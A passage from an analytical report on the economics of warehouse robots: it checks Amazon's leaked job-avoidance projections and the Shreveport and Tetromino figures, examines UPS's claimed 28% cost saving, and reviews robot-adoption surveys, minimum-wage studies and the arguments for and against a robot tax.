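The reply contains no alternative figures. It is a reasonable warning about the 160,000 figure, because a robotics team has reason to be optimistic about robots. It is less convincing about the 2033 projection, which executives considered solid enough to show the board.

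### Does the saving match the jobs?

Amazon's pay provides a check on the first projection. If the number of avoided jobs grows evenly to 160,000 over three years, it reaches about 53,000 at the end of the first year and 107,000 at the end of the second. The saving per job then depends on when in each year Amazon avoids the jobs.

| How the avoided jobs build up | Years of work avoided, 2025 to 2027 | Labour saving per year of work |
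| --- | --- | --- |
| Each year's third is missing from 1 January | 320,000 | $39,400 |
| Jobs disappear steadily through each year | 240,000 | $52,500 |

Median pay for Amazon's full-time American employees was $47,990 in 2024 and $53,211 in 2025, according to Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), so the two estimates are close to the median. But the median includes office staff, and a worker costs the company more than their pay. Amazon says its warehouse and transport staff earn an average of more than $30 an hour including benefits, or over $60,000 for a full-time year of 2,000 hours.

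Both estimates are below $60,000, so the plan looks slightly cautious, if anything. At $30 an hour, $39,400 pays for about 25 hours of work a week and $52,500 for about 34, so the gap would disappear if many of the avoided jobs were part-time. It would also shrink if the robots arrived late in the period, because the same $12.6 billion would then come from fewer years of work.

The 160,000 figure for Amazon almost certainly refers to jobs, not hires, though press reports use the two words interchangeably. If recruits stay only eight months, as the company's turnover before the pandemic implied, 160,000 of them do about 107,000 years of work. The saving would then be $118,000 per year of work, almost twice what a full-time worker costs a year.

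Wall Street's estimates support Amazon's figures less than they seem to. The investment bank Morgan Stanley had expected Amazon's robotic warehouses to save $2 billion to $4 billion a year by 2027. After the Times report, it raised its estimate to as much as $10 billion a year, according to GeekWire's *Amazon meets the media*. The bank seems to have multiplied the leaked figure of 160,000 jobs by the cost of a worker, since that many full-time workers at $30 an hour cost $9.6 billion a year. The leaked plan implies a saving of $6.3 billion to $7 billion in 2027. The bank's earlier estimate is the more useful comparison because it did not rely on the leak, and it is much lower.

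### What the robots would cost

The $12.6 billion is a saving in labour costs, before subtracting the price and upkeep of the robots, which Amazon does not publish. Suppose the robots cost $10 billion at the start of 2025 and their upkeep is 15% of that price each year, as in the UPS example. If the number of avoided jobs grows steadily, Amazon would save about $1.4 billion on labour in 2025, $4.2 billion in 2026 and $7 billion in 2027. After upkeep, it would have recovered about $8.1 billion of the price by the end of 2027. It would recover the rest in the spring of 2028 if it avoided all 160,000 jobs throughout that year.

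That is a payback period of a little over three years. It is about twice the period Pickle advertises for its truck unloader, but still attractive for equipment that lasts seven years. The result depends heavily on the assumed price. If the price were $20 billion, upkeep would double too, and Amazon would have recovered only $3.6 billion of the price by the end of 2027.

### Is 30 cents an item plausible?

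At $30 an hour, 30 cents pays for 36 seconds of work. In the *Stow* study, people put 243 items an hour on shelves, which is about 15 seconds each. A robot that took over only stowing could not save 30 cents an item, even if it cost nothing, so the saving would have to come from several steps.

A rough estimate for a whole building is close to Amazon's figure. At Wilmington, about 4,500 people handle about five million items a week. If they all worked 40 hours at $30 an hour, labour would cost about $1.08 an item. A 25% cut in labour, the figure in the leaked documents for Amazon's most advanced warehouse, would save 27 cents an item. The Wilmington count may include items arriving as well as items leaving, which would make both the labour cost and the saving per item sold higher.

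A saving of 30 cents per item is believable for an automated building. It would be much more ambitious as an average over everything Amazon sells by 2027, because many items would still pass through older buildings. The published summaries don't make clear which is meant. Dividing $12.6 billion by 30 cents does not give the number of items in the plan, because the total covers three years and the 30 cents may apply only to the last.

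### Shreveport

The strongest evidence for Amazon's plan is its Shreveport fulfilment centre, which opened in 2024 and which the company treats as a template. According to the internal documents, automation let Amazon employ about 25% fewer workers there that year than it would have needed without it. With more robots in 2026, Amazon expected the site to need about half as many workers as its earlier methods would for a similar volume.

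At a press event the same week, Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, said Shreveport had added about 2,500 new roles and was "not a net job killer". Both accounts can be true because Brady compared the building with no building, while the documents compared it with a conventional one of the same capacity.

Amazon has said Shreveport will employ 2,500 people once it is fully running. If that is 25% fewer than a conventional building would need, Amazon would avoid about 830 jobs. If it is half as many, Amazon would avoid 2,500. Brady's figure is easier to verify because people can count a building's staff. Amazon's estimate of a conventional building's staff is internal, and the 25% comes from a year in which Shreveport was still starting up.

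If robots cut staffing by 25%, they avoid 830 jobs and save about $50 million a year at $60,000 a worker. On the seven-year terms used for the UPS robot, that saving would justify spending about $140 million more on equipment than a conventional building needs. If they cut staffing by half, they avoid 2,500 jobs, which would justify spending about $420 million more.

At Keith and La's $150 to $200 per square foot, all the automation in a building of Shreveport's size, 3 million square feet, would cost $450 million to $600 million. A conventional Amazon building already has conveyors and shelf-carrying robots, so the extra cost should be lower. Even so, a 25% saving might not cover the extra cost, though a 50% saving probably would.

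It is unclear whether Shreveport has reached the halfway mark. Some of the remaining work is hard to automate. People still pack trucks because machines are too slow at fitting differently shaped parcels into a trailer, according to GlobeSt's *Amazon boosts warehouse efficiency with robotic overhaul* (2025).

### Can forty Shreveports avoid 160,000 jobs?

Amazon planned to copy the Shreveport design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. If each site employed 2,500 people, and that was 25% fewer than it would otherwise need, the sites would avoid about 33,000 jobs in total. If it was 50% fewer, they would avoid 100,000. Even then, Amazon would have to avoid another 60,000 jobs elsewhere.

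The real total is probably lower. The first copy opened in Virginia Beach in April 2025. In 2023, Virginia's governor announced about 1,000 planned full-time jobs across the fulfilment centre and a delivery station. Forty buildings with 1,000 jobs each would avoid about 40,000 jobs if that were half the usual staff. Sites that open late in 2027 would also have little time to save anything within the three years.

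Most of the 160,000 would therefore have to come from older buildings that Amazon refits, as it planned to do at Stone Mountain, or from other parts of the network. This is possible, since Amazon has more than 300 robotic facilities. The weakest point in the three-year projection is that it depends on fast progress at many buildings that Amazon did not design for the new machines, and Shreveport provides little evidence about those.

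### The projection for 2033

If sales double over eight years and headcount stays level, each worker has to handle twice as many items, which requires productivity growth of about 9% a year. Ocado Retail's warehouses managed 11% in the latest year, so the rate is achievable for a while. Sustaining it for eight years across a network that still sorts much of its mail by hand would be much harder.

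The 600,000 figure also depends on what Amazon assumed would happen without the robots. The company had about 1.2 million American employees at the time, so doubling sales with no gain in productivity would have taken another 1.2 million, twice the number in the documents. The projection makes sense only if Amazon expected to become about a third more productive anyway, or if many jobs, such as those in offices, don't grow with sales.

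| Productivity gain Amazon would have made anyway | American workers needed in 2033 | Jobs avoided by keeping 1.2 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| One third | 1.8 million | 600,000 |
| One half | 1.6 million | 400,000 |

Headlines could therefore differ widely even when they describe the same robots and the same final headcount. Brady said the projected decline in hiring was speculation and that nobody can predict what will happen in a decade. That objection is fair for the 2033 projection but weaker for a plan that ends in 2027.

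Amazon has some experience of growing without adding people. It employed about 1.6 million worldwide at the end of 2021 and 1.576 million at the end of 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *How many employees does Amazon have in 2026?* (2026). Part of this flat trend is probably a correction after Amazon's hiring rush during the pandemic.

### Project Tetromino

The leaked figures for Project Tetromino, Amazon's concept for automated delivery stations, are more specific. Amazon would spend $103 million on a pilot site in 2028 and about $85 million on each of five more in 2029, then add ten in 2030, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is developing fully automated last-mile delivery stations* (2026), which draws on the Business Insider report. If the last ten also cost $85 million each, the total would be nearly $1.4 billion. According to the documents, a station would process parcels about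 2.5 times as fast as the current design.

On the seven-year terms used above, an $85 million station costs about $30 million a year, which would pay about 500 full-time workers at $30 an hour. Spread over 15 years, it costs about $24 million a year, or the pay of about 400 workers. Part of the price presumably goes on a building that Amazon would need with or without robots, so the robots would have to replace fewer workers than this to break even.

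Even so, few ordinary delivery stations are likely to have that many jobs to save. The investment makes more sense if one automated station replaces two or three ordinary ones, because it then has to save only about 200 jobs at each. Amazon would need enough parcels in one area to fill the automated station. If the station served a wider area, vans would have to drive further, which hurt Kroger.

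The order of spending limits Amazon's risk. The company would commit only $103 million before it had a working station, and could cancel the other $1.3 billion if the pilot did poorly. But with only one year between the pilot and the next five sites, it would have little time to learn from the results.

Amazon disputes the reported details, though its spokesperson Brad Glasser did not say which were wrong. He told GeekWire that the project was an "early-stage concept", one of many that the company regularly evaluates and that change a lot. The dollar figures are best read as one version of a proposal. They suggest what Amazon thinks such a station might cost, but they are not evidence that it will build sixteen.

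### What UPS reports

UPS's figures are less detailed than those in the Amazon leaks, but they describe buildings already in operation. In July 2026 its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that 68.5% of American volume passed through automated buildings, up from 64% a year earlier. She said the cost per piece in an automated building was "about 28% lower" than in a non-automated one, according to Supply Chain Dive. UPS began the year with 127 automated buildings and planned to add 24 during 2026.

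Even if the 28% saving is accurate, UPS's total costs fall by less than that. Suppose a package costs $1 to handle in a conventional building and 72 cents in an automated one. The average is then 82.1 cents with 64% of packages in automated buildings and 80.8 cents with 68.5%. A year of expansion therefore cut the average by only about 1.5%. Moving every remaining package to automated buildings would cut it by another 11%.

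These savings also apply only to work inside the buildings, as far as Tomé's wording shows. Drivers still have to deliver each parcel.

### Why the 28% gap is not the effect of the robots

UPS did not choose at random which buildings to automate, so automation is probably not the only reason their average costs differ from those of other buildings. The newest buildings are likely to be larger, better laid out and closer to the right roads, so they would probably be cheaper to run than old ones even if people did all the sorting.

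UPS also decides where its packages go, and a busy building looks cheaper per package than a quiet one. If two identical buildings each had fixed costs of $10 million a year and variable costs of 30 cents a package, the busier one would have a lower cost per package because it would spread its fixed costs over more packages.

| | Packages a year | Cost per package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each building, with work shared equally | 25 million | 70 cents |
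| First building, after UPS sends it 7 million more | 32 million | 61 cents |
| Second building, after losing 7 million | 18 million | 86 cents |

The first building is now 28% cheaper per package than the second, although the two have the same equipment. UPS has saved nothing, because the total cost is $35 million either way. If the company routes packages to its automated hubs, as the rising automated share suggests, some of the reported gap must come from higher volume rather than automation. UPS saves money from this shift only when it closes the second building and stops paying its fixed costs.

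UPS is doing that on a large scale. Its finance chief, Brian Dykes, said the company would close nearly 150 buildings over 2025 and 2026. Closures also affect the comparison. If UPS closes its most expensive conventional buildings first, the average cost of the rest falls and the gap narrows, even though the machines work as before. The gap widens if it automates its best conventional buildings, because those left have a higher average cost. The reported 28% could therefore overstate or understate the effect of automation, though new buildings and routing both tend to inflate the figure.

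The kind of package also affects cost. Sorting machines handle ordinary boxes easily, but odd shapes need more help. If conventional buildings receive more odd-shaped packages, their cost per piece is higher as a result, and robots wouldn't remove that extra cost.

It is also unclear whether the 28% includes the cost of the machines. If it covers only running costs, and the machines cost, say, 20 cents per package, the saving on a package that costs $1 to handle would fall from 28 cents to 8 cents.

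A better test would track the same buildings before and after UPS automated them, and compare them over the same months with similar buildings it had not yet automated. UPS must have the data, since it has been automating buildings in stages. Until it publishes such a comparison, the 28% figure is good evidence that automated buildings are cheaper to run, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much automation would cut a given old building's running costs.

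### What UPS's third-quarter results add

UPS's adjusted cost per American package rose 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while daily volume fell 3.3%, according to Pham (2026), in *United Parcel Service (UPS) Q3 2026 Earnings*. Automation may still have saved money, because other changes also pushed up the average. If every cost were fixed, a 3.3% fall in volume would by itself raise the cost per package by 3.4%. UPS had also dropped many Amazon packages that earned little, and a company's average cost rises when it drops its cheapest work.

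Profit margins on American deliveries rose from 6.4% to 7.0% of revenue because revenue per package grew 6.1%, faster than cost. The increase reflects higher prices and a different mix of customers at least as much as machinery. An improvement of about 1.5% a year in handling costs is too small to show up against such changes.

Tomé said UPS was entering the holidays with "the most automated and efficient network in our history" (Yamanouchi, 2026, *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue*). The remark gives no new figure for the automated share or the cost gap.

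UPS also said it was on track to save $3 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026). Much of that must come from handling fewer packages. Stock Alarm (2026) reports that UPS said on its July call it had removed about $4.5 billion of expense related to the Amazon volume it gave up. A company that closes buildings and cuts jobs because it has less to deliver would save much of that money without buying robots.

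If all 400 of Pickle's truck-unloading robots ran three shifts and each saved about $73,000 a year, as in the earlier example, UPS would save about $29 million a year, or about 1% of the $3 billion target. UPS planned to begin installing them only in the second half of 2026.

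## Which warehouses adopt robots, and do wages and taxes explain the pattern?

Amazon and UPS are far from typical. In the 2023 round of the Annual Business Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to American firms of all sizes, only 1.3% of firms used robots to make products or provide services. The share rose from 0.8% of firms with one to four employees to 21.5% of those with 25,000 or more, according to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a newsletter article on the survey's tables.

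Much of that gap has little to do with cost, because 71% of firms said that robots did not apply to their business. Most of the smallest firms are businesses like law offices and dry cleaners. But the gap remains among firms that have a use for robots, where about 19% of the smallest use them, compared with 79% of the largest. The corresponding shares for specialised software are 78% and 92%. The figures for the largest firms rest on a few hundred answers, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single number.

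### What the official figures count

The survey's 2016–18 figures look higher, with about 1.8% of firms reporting low, moderate or high use of robots, according to *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*, a table from NCSES, the American government's centre for science statistics. That probably doesn't mean robot use fell, because the older table has no "not applicable" answer and the two rounds aren't directly comparable. In *Automation and the Workforce*, Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied over 300,000 firms' answers to the 2019 survey and also found that robot use was low and concentrated in large firms.

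European firms seem to use robots more than American firms do. In 2018, 7% of European Union enterprises with at least ten employees used robots, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Science|Business' *A quarter of EU's large companies use robots* reports a share of 5% among firms with 10 to 49 employees, 12% among medium-sized firms and over 25% among those with 250 or more. In the American survey for 2016–18, about 2.6% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used robots, roughly half the European share. The surveys' questions differed, and Europe may simply have more small manufacturers.

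These surveys cover all kinds of work, and the best official evidence on warehouses comes from a Eurostat question about service robots, which do jobs outside industrial production. Of the firms that had them, 44% used them for warehouse management, according to Daily Sabah (2019). Since only 7% of firms used any robot, at most about 3% used one for this purpose, and the true share must have been lower because most robot users had industrial robots. Larger firms also seem more likely to use service robots in warehouses. Among Spanish industrial firms that appear to use service robots, 49% of those with 10 to 49 employees use them for warehouse work, compared with 73% of those with 250 or more, according to figures from INE, Spain's statistics office.

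More recent figures don't fill the gap. Eurostat has no 2022 data on what enterprises use service robots for, according to Eurofound's *Share of enterprises using service robots in the EU, by purpose* (2024). The US Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* gives robot counts from the 2022 Economic Census, but only for factories.

American retail companies spent $3.55 billion on robotic equipment in 2022, up from $1.32 billion in 2021, according to the Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment*. Few shops use robots, so much of the increase probably went to the warehouses of online and chain retailers. Manufacturing, retail and construction together accounted for $11.4 billion of the $13.0 billion total, which leaves about $1.5 billion for all other sectors combined, including independent warehouse operators.

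Industry estimates differ in what they count. The logistics company DHL estimated in 2016 that 80% of warehouses had no automation, 15% had mechanical equipment such as conveyors, and 5% were automated. DHL counted warehouses, while the official surveys count firms, so Amazon's 300 robotic buildings would count as 300 in DHL's estimate and as one in the surveys. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts the robots that suppliers report selling, so its figures don't show how many warehouses have none.

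### Why large, busy warehouses buy first

The newsletter article explains the gap between small and large firms by the cost of fitting a robot to a particular workplace. A robot needs fixtures, safety equipment and weeks of on-site adjustment, whereas software works in any office. ITIF's *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch* (2023), a paper from a Washington think tank that favours automation, also attributes slow adoption in warehouses mostly to cost and the difficulty of refitting old buildings.

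Suppose a warehouse has to spend $500,000 on software, layout changes and training before its first robot can work, and no more on setup for later robots. Spread over seven years at 10% interest, that adds $102,700 a year. If each robot costs as much as the UPS truck unloader and replaces labour at $30 an hour, the break-even point depends heavily on how many the firm buys.

| Robots at the site | Set-up cost per robot, per year | Break-even hours per robot, per year |
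| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $102,700 | 6,980 |
| 5 | $20,500 | 4,240 |
| 25 | $4,100 | 3,690 |
| 100 | $1,000 | 3,590 |

A warehouse with one robot would have to run it for more than three weekday shifts, while a warehouse with a hundred would need fewer than two. The $500,000 is an invented figure. It is surely too high for a truck unloader, which needs little preparation, and could be too low for racks and cranes.

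Large warehouses are also more likely to run several shifts. A robot that works one weekday shift runs 2,000 hours a year, far short of its break-even point even without set-up costs. This is another reason firms of different sizes make different choices at the same wages and robot prices, and the surveys can't separate the effect of shifts from that of the fitting cost.

A robot works more hours when goods are uniform because it can handle more of what arrives. On a dock that runs 6,000 hours a year, a robot that can handle 60% of the boxes gets about 3,600 hours of work and saves the firm $1,400 a year. At 50%, the firm loses $16,600 a year. Car factories illustrate this because they make large numbers of similar parts. Only 15% of American plants that make vehicles and other transport equipment have robots, but those plants employ 49% of the industry's workers. In warehouses, parcels in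 standard boxes come closest to that uniformity, and a mixture of mops, pillows and garden hoses is furthest from it.

The length of a customer's contract matters most to logistics companies that run warehouses for others. If a company has to recover the price of the UPS robot in three years instead of seven, the break-even point rises from 3,550 hours a year to about 5,520. A logistics company with short contracts may therefore not automate a dock that a retailer would, unless it can rent the robot or move it to another customer.

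Firms buy robots for other reasons besides saving labour. In the 2023 survey, 50.8% of firms that used robots said they wanted to automate work that people did, 43.6% wanted more reliable processes and 41.8% wanted better or more reliable products, according to the Census Bureau (2025). The differences between these shares are not statistically significant. Higher wages should affect the first motive much more than the others.

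### Does dearer labour speed adoption?

If the loaded wage rises by 10%, from $30 to $33 an hour, the UPS robot's break-even point falls from about 3,550 hours a year to 3,230. That changes the decision only for docks whose yearly hours of work fall between those two figures. The effect of higher wages therefore depends on how many workplaces were already close to buying.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, test whether scarce labour leads firms to automate. They measure scarcity by the ageing of the workforce because, they argue, younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work. In their model, a firm automates a task when the wage of middle-aged workers, divided by a worker's productivity relative to a machine's, exceeds the price of renting a machine. As the workforce ages, this wage rises and firms automate more tasks.

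In "Demographics and Automation", Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, measuring ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. A rise of 10 percentage points in that ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about three over the period. Ageing explained about 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries. They estimate that the gap in robot adoption between the United States and Germany would have been half as large if the United States had aged like Germany.

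Several checks support their explanation. Current and expected ageing predicted robot adoption, while past ageing did not, as one would expect if firms buy robots to prepare for labour shortages. Ageing had no similar effect on the use of computers or manual machine tools, which don't replace production workers in the same way. Acemoglu and Restrepo also used birth rates from 1950 to 1985 to predict ageing, so migration in response to new technology couldn't explain the result. Countries with low birth rates could still differ from others in ways that encourage robot adoption.

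The study covers manufacturing, mining, construction and utilities, but not warehouses. Its model also assumes that firms rent only the machine time they use, so it leaves out the cost of idle robots, which is the most important problem for warehouses. A warehouse that buys robots pays for them even when they are idle, so the same rise in wages could lead a busy warehouse to automate but not a quiet one.

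Minimum wages offer a more direct test because a government can raise them in one place and not in the next. In *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, Fan, Hu and Tang used Chinese customs records to identify firms that imported robots. They compared neighbouring cities on opposite sides of a provincial border, where minimum wages differed but local conditions were presumably similar. The minimum wage had almost no effect on robot adoption between 2004 and 2007, but between 2008 and 2012 a 10% rise increased the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points.

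That is a large effect relative to the average of 0.19%, but it means only about one extra adopter for every 900 firms. The effect was stronger among productive firms, private firms and firms in the richer coastal region. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, by Freeman, Liu and colleagues, uses robot imports from 2001 to 2012 and also finds that minimum wages raised adoption, more so in large firms. The larger effect in large firms is consistent with the fixed cost of installing robots. Both studies use data on imported robots, so they offer little evidence about the locally made machines that Chinese warehouses could buy later.

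The most recent American evidence is *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a working paper by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that covers about 240,000 single-site manufacturing firms between 1992 and 2021. Among firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with 8.4% more robot adoption, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. A comparison of whole states gave almost the same result, about 8%.

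The paper identifies adopters by their first robot imports from countries such as Japan, Germany and Switzerland, so it misses firms that bought only American robots. It also leaves out firms with several sites, which are the most likely to have big warehouses. The 8% increase it finds is relative to a low adoption rate, so it would mean few extra adopters in any year. Robert Seamans, one of the economists involved, warned that the finding "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful", according to NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution*.

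### The nearest evidence on warehouses

Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, come closer to warehouses, but they measure jobs, not machines. They used American household survey data from 1980 to 2015 on people with no more than a high-school education. For each occupation they calculated how routine the work was:

routine task intensity = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A)

R, M and A are the amounts of routine, manual and abstract work in the job. Routine work follows a fixed sequence that a machine could repeat, while manual work is hard to predict. Lordan and Neumark counted an occupation as automatable if it ranked in the top third on this scale. They then tested whether the share of low-skilled workers in such jobs fell after a state raised its minimum wage.

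A 10% higher minimum wage cut the share by 0.31 percentage points, from an average of about 30%. The share fell by 0.52 points in transport, from an average of 22%. American statistics normally count warehousing as part of transport. The estimated fall was larger in manufacturing, but less precise. Lordan and Neumark found no clear effect in wholesale trade, which also includes many warehouses.

The result for transport doesn't prove that firms bought robots, because employers could also have cut routine jobs by closing a site or reorganising the work, and the category includes lorry and bus companies as well as warehouses. People in automatable transport jobs also did not become more likely to be out of work in the following year. When Lordan and Neumark allowed each state its own long-run trend, most of their estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out no effect. They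 argue that such trends are a poor test over 35 years.

Minimum wage increases are also a weak test of whether higher pay leads today's warehouses to automate, because most warehouse workers earn well above the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour and the higher minimums in many states. A higher minimum would raise warehouse pay mainly through competition for workers with shops and restaurants. The studies support the prediction that higher labour costs speed up automation in factories, but whether they do so in warehouses, and by how much, remains largely untested.

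### JD.com and automation at lower wages

Comparisons between countries show that high wages aren't necessary for robot adoption. In Eurostat's figures for 2018, Spain had the highest share of firms with robots, at 11%, followed by Denmark and Finland at 10%, though wages are much higher in Denmark. Italy had 9%. The lowest shares were 1% in Cyprus and 3% in Estonia, Greece, Lithuania, Hungary and Romania. Differences in industry may explain more of the ranking than differences in pay.

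JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, is the best-known example among warehouse operators. In 2018, press reports described a JD.com warehouse near Shanghai that could handle about 200,000 orders a day with four employees, who looked after the robots. In October 2025 the company said it planned to buy three million robots over five years, about three times as many as Amazon had deployed by then.

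At Chinese wages, a robot that cost as much as the UPS truck unloader could not break even. If an hour of labour costs $6, which may be too high, the robot would have to work nearly 17,800 hours a year, about twice as many as a year has. A robot that ran three shifts, or 6,000 hours a year, would break even at a price of about $101,000, a third of what UPS apparently paid. JD.com can make automation profitable if its robots are cheap enough and its buildings are busy enough. Both seem likely, since China has many robot makers and JD.com sells to hundreds of millions of people.

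A firm's automation plans may reflect expectations as well as current pay. If it expects wages to rise or young workers to become scarcer, it has a reason to learn early how to run automated warehouses, as the link between future ageing and robot adoption suggests.

### How taxes treat a robot and a worker

A company can deduct wages from its taxable profit in the year it pays them, but it normally has to spread the deduction for a machine over several years, which makes that deduction worth less in today's money. American tax law reduces this disadvantage with a first-year write-off. The write-off covered the full price of equipment after the 2017 tax reform, then began to shrink, and was due to fall to 40% in 2025 and zero from 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, permanently restored the full write-off for equipment acquired after 19 January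 2025.

The effect on one robot is simple to calculate. Let τ be the tax rate on profits, z the present value of the deductions for each dollar of the price, and a the factor that turns a price into yearly instalments (0.2054 for seven years at 10%). With P as the price, M as the yearly upkeep and W as the loaded wage, the number of hours at which the robot breaks even after tax is:

H* = [a × P × (1 − τz) + M × (1 − τ)] / [W × (1 − τ)]

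With a full write-off at the time of purchase, z is 1, and (1 − τ) cancels from the top and bottom. The tax on profits then does not affect the choice between the robot and the worker.

The table applies the formula to the UPS robot, with the same price, upkeep and wage as before. It uses the 21% federal tax rate and assumes that UPS has enough profit to use every deduction and gets the first one immediately. Without a bonus, firms normally deduct the price of warehouse equipment on a five-year schedule, with 20% in the first year and 32% in the second.

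| Tax rule | Value today of the tax saved on the price | After-tax cost per year | Break-even hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-year schedule | $53,600 | $86,200 | 3,640 |
| 40% at once, the rest on the schedule | $57,400 | $85,400 | 3,600 |
| Full write-off | $63,000 | $84,200 | 3,550 |
| Full write-off, with the whole price borrowed | $83,700 | $80,000 | 3,370 |

The full write-off is worth about $9,400 more per robot than the five-year schedule, or 3% of the robot's price. It lowers the break-even point by only about 80 hours a year. For a firm with a 15% hurdle rate, the difference would be about $13,000, still a small part of the price. The write-off may matter more to firms that are short of cash, because the tax savings come sooner.

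Borrowing changes the result more, because the firm can deduct the interest as well as the price. The tax system then subsidises the robot. The warehouse building gets less favourable treatment under the same law, because the firm must generally spread the deduction for it over 39 years.

The employer's payroll tax moves the break-even point more than twice as far as the write-off does. An American employer pays 7.65% of most workers' wages towards Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health schemes, and the worker pays the same amount. On pay of $22 an hour, the employer's share is $1.68. Without it, and with the firm's other costs unchanged, the UPS robot would break even at about 3,760 hours instead of 3,550.

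Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue more broadly that the tax system favours machines. They estimate that effective taxes take at least 25% of the return to labour but only about 5% of the return to equipment and software after the 2017 reform. The labour figure includes taxes that workers pay, which raise a firm's costs only if they push up wages. This is partly why the gap looks so much larger than the effect on one robot.

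In their model, the gap leads firms to automate tasks that machines do only slightly more cheaply than people. The best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. If that were politically impossible, smaller reforms that include a tax on automation could raise it by 1.1% to 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how easily firms switch between workers and machines, and the model describes the whole economy, not warehouses.

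### Have write-offs cut jobs?

Evidence from American factories points the other way. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) uses census data on manufacturing plants to study the first-year write-off, which Congress introduced in 2002. The write-off is worth more in industries that buy long-lived equipment, because they would otherwise wait longest for their deductions. The paper compares plants in those industries with other plants before and after the write-off was introduced.

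Plants that gained more from the write-off increased investment and employment, and their average wages did not rise. Curtis and colleagues explain that cheaper equipment lowered the plants' costs, so they expanded and hired more people to run the machines. Plants with lower labour costs increased their investment more, but we would expect the opposite if firms were mainly using the tax break to replace expensive workers.

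This is stronger evidence of the write-off's effect on factory jobs than a model provides, but it may not apply to warehouse robots. The write-off covers all kinds of equipment, and robots made up only 1.1% of American equipment spending in 2022, according to the Census Bureau's spending survey. A new machine tool usually needs an operator, whereas a truck-unloading robot takes over most of one person's work. An average across all equipment could hide job losses caused by the small share that replaces workers.

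Lower costs also help a factory win sales from competitors, partly at other plants' expense. Comparing more and less favoured plants can't fully measure those losses. A warehouse would need more orders to make the same gains, and Kroger's experience showed that cheaper picking doesn't always bring them.

### The case for a robot tax

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates is one of the best-known supporters of a robot tax. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the "tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines". In September 2026 he argued that robots should pay the payroll taxes that the workers they replace would have paid (TechSpot, *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes*, 2026).

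If a warehouse paid both halves of the payroll tax, 15.3% of a $22 hourly wage, for each hour of labour a robot replaced, the UPS robot would cost another $3.37 an hour. Its break-even point would rise from about 3,550 hours a year to about 4,000. The robot would still be worth buying for a busy dock with three shifts, but it would save about $53,000 a year instead of $73,000. A tax of this size would mostly stop purchases that were barely worthwhile.

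The argument for a tax is strongest for those purchases. The robot that replaces 3,600 hours of labour a year saves the firm only $1,400. If the people it replaces don't find other work, the government loses about $12,100 a year in payroll taxes, before counting their lost income tax and any benefits they claim. The firm has no reason to consider that loss. The loss disappears if the workers soon find jobs at similar pay, so the argument depends on whether they do.

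Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, proposed a robot tax in October 2025. Sanders (2025), in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, described the dispute over AI and robotics as being about "who will benefit from them and who will be hurt". A report that month by his staff on the Senate's labour committee recommended levying the tax on large corporations and giving the money to workers whom AI had harmed. The recommendation was not a bill, so its effect on any warehouse would depend on the tax rate and the definition of a robot.

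### The case against it

Defining a robot is a serious problem for a robot tax. Amazon's shelf-carriers are obviously robots, but conveyors and the cranes in automated storage systems also replace carrying. A tax on each machine would favour one large crane over a hundred small robots that did the same work. A tax on replaced labour would avoid that, but officials would have to estimate how many people a firm would have hired without the machines. Outsiders can't check that figure in Amazon's leaked plans.

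Lowering taxes on labour would avoid both difficulties. Abolishing the employer's half of the payroll tax would raise the UPS robot's break-even point by as much as charging that half for every hour of work the robot replaces. Congress would not have to decide whether machines such as sorters count as robots, but it would have to replace the lost revenue.

A tax also discourages robots that are much better than the manual alternative. The busy three-shift dock would pay more tax than the marginal one, because its robots replace more labour. Robots that spare people heavy lifting would cost more too. Retailers would probably pass on part of the tax in higher prices. Unlike factories, warehouses can't easily escape a national tax by moving abroad, because they have to stay close to their customers.

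Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, used a model of the American economy in which older workers in routine jobs can't easily change occupation, while young people can choose different careers. They found that the government should tax robots only until those older workers retire. That argument is probably weaker for warehouses than for factories, because many pickers stay only months and have less invested in the occupation.

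Tax policy has mostly favored automation, as the 2025 write-off shows. South Korea came closest to a robot tax in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for investment in automation without taxing the machines themselves.

Newer American proposals focus on AI companies. In June 2026 Sanders released the text of a bill to tax them and put the revenue in a national investment fund, which would pay dividends to the public and fund housing and other needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax on tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. The revenue would pay for work in areas such as construction and child care if AI caused mass unemployment.

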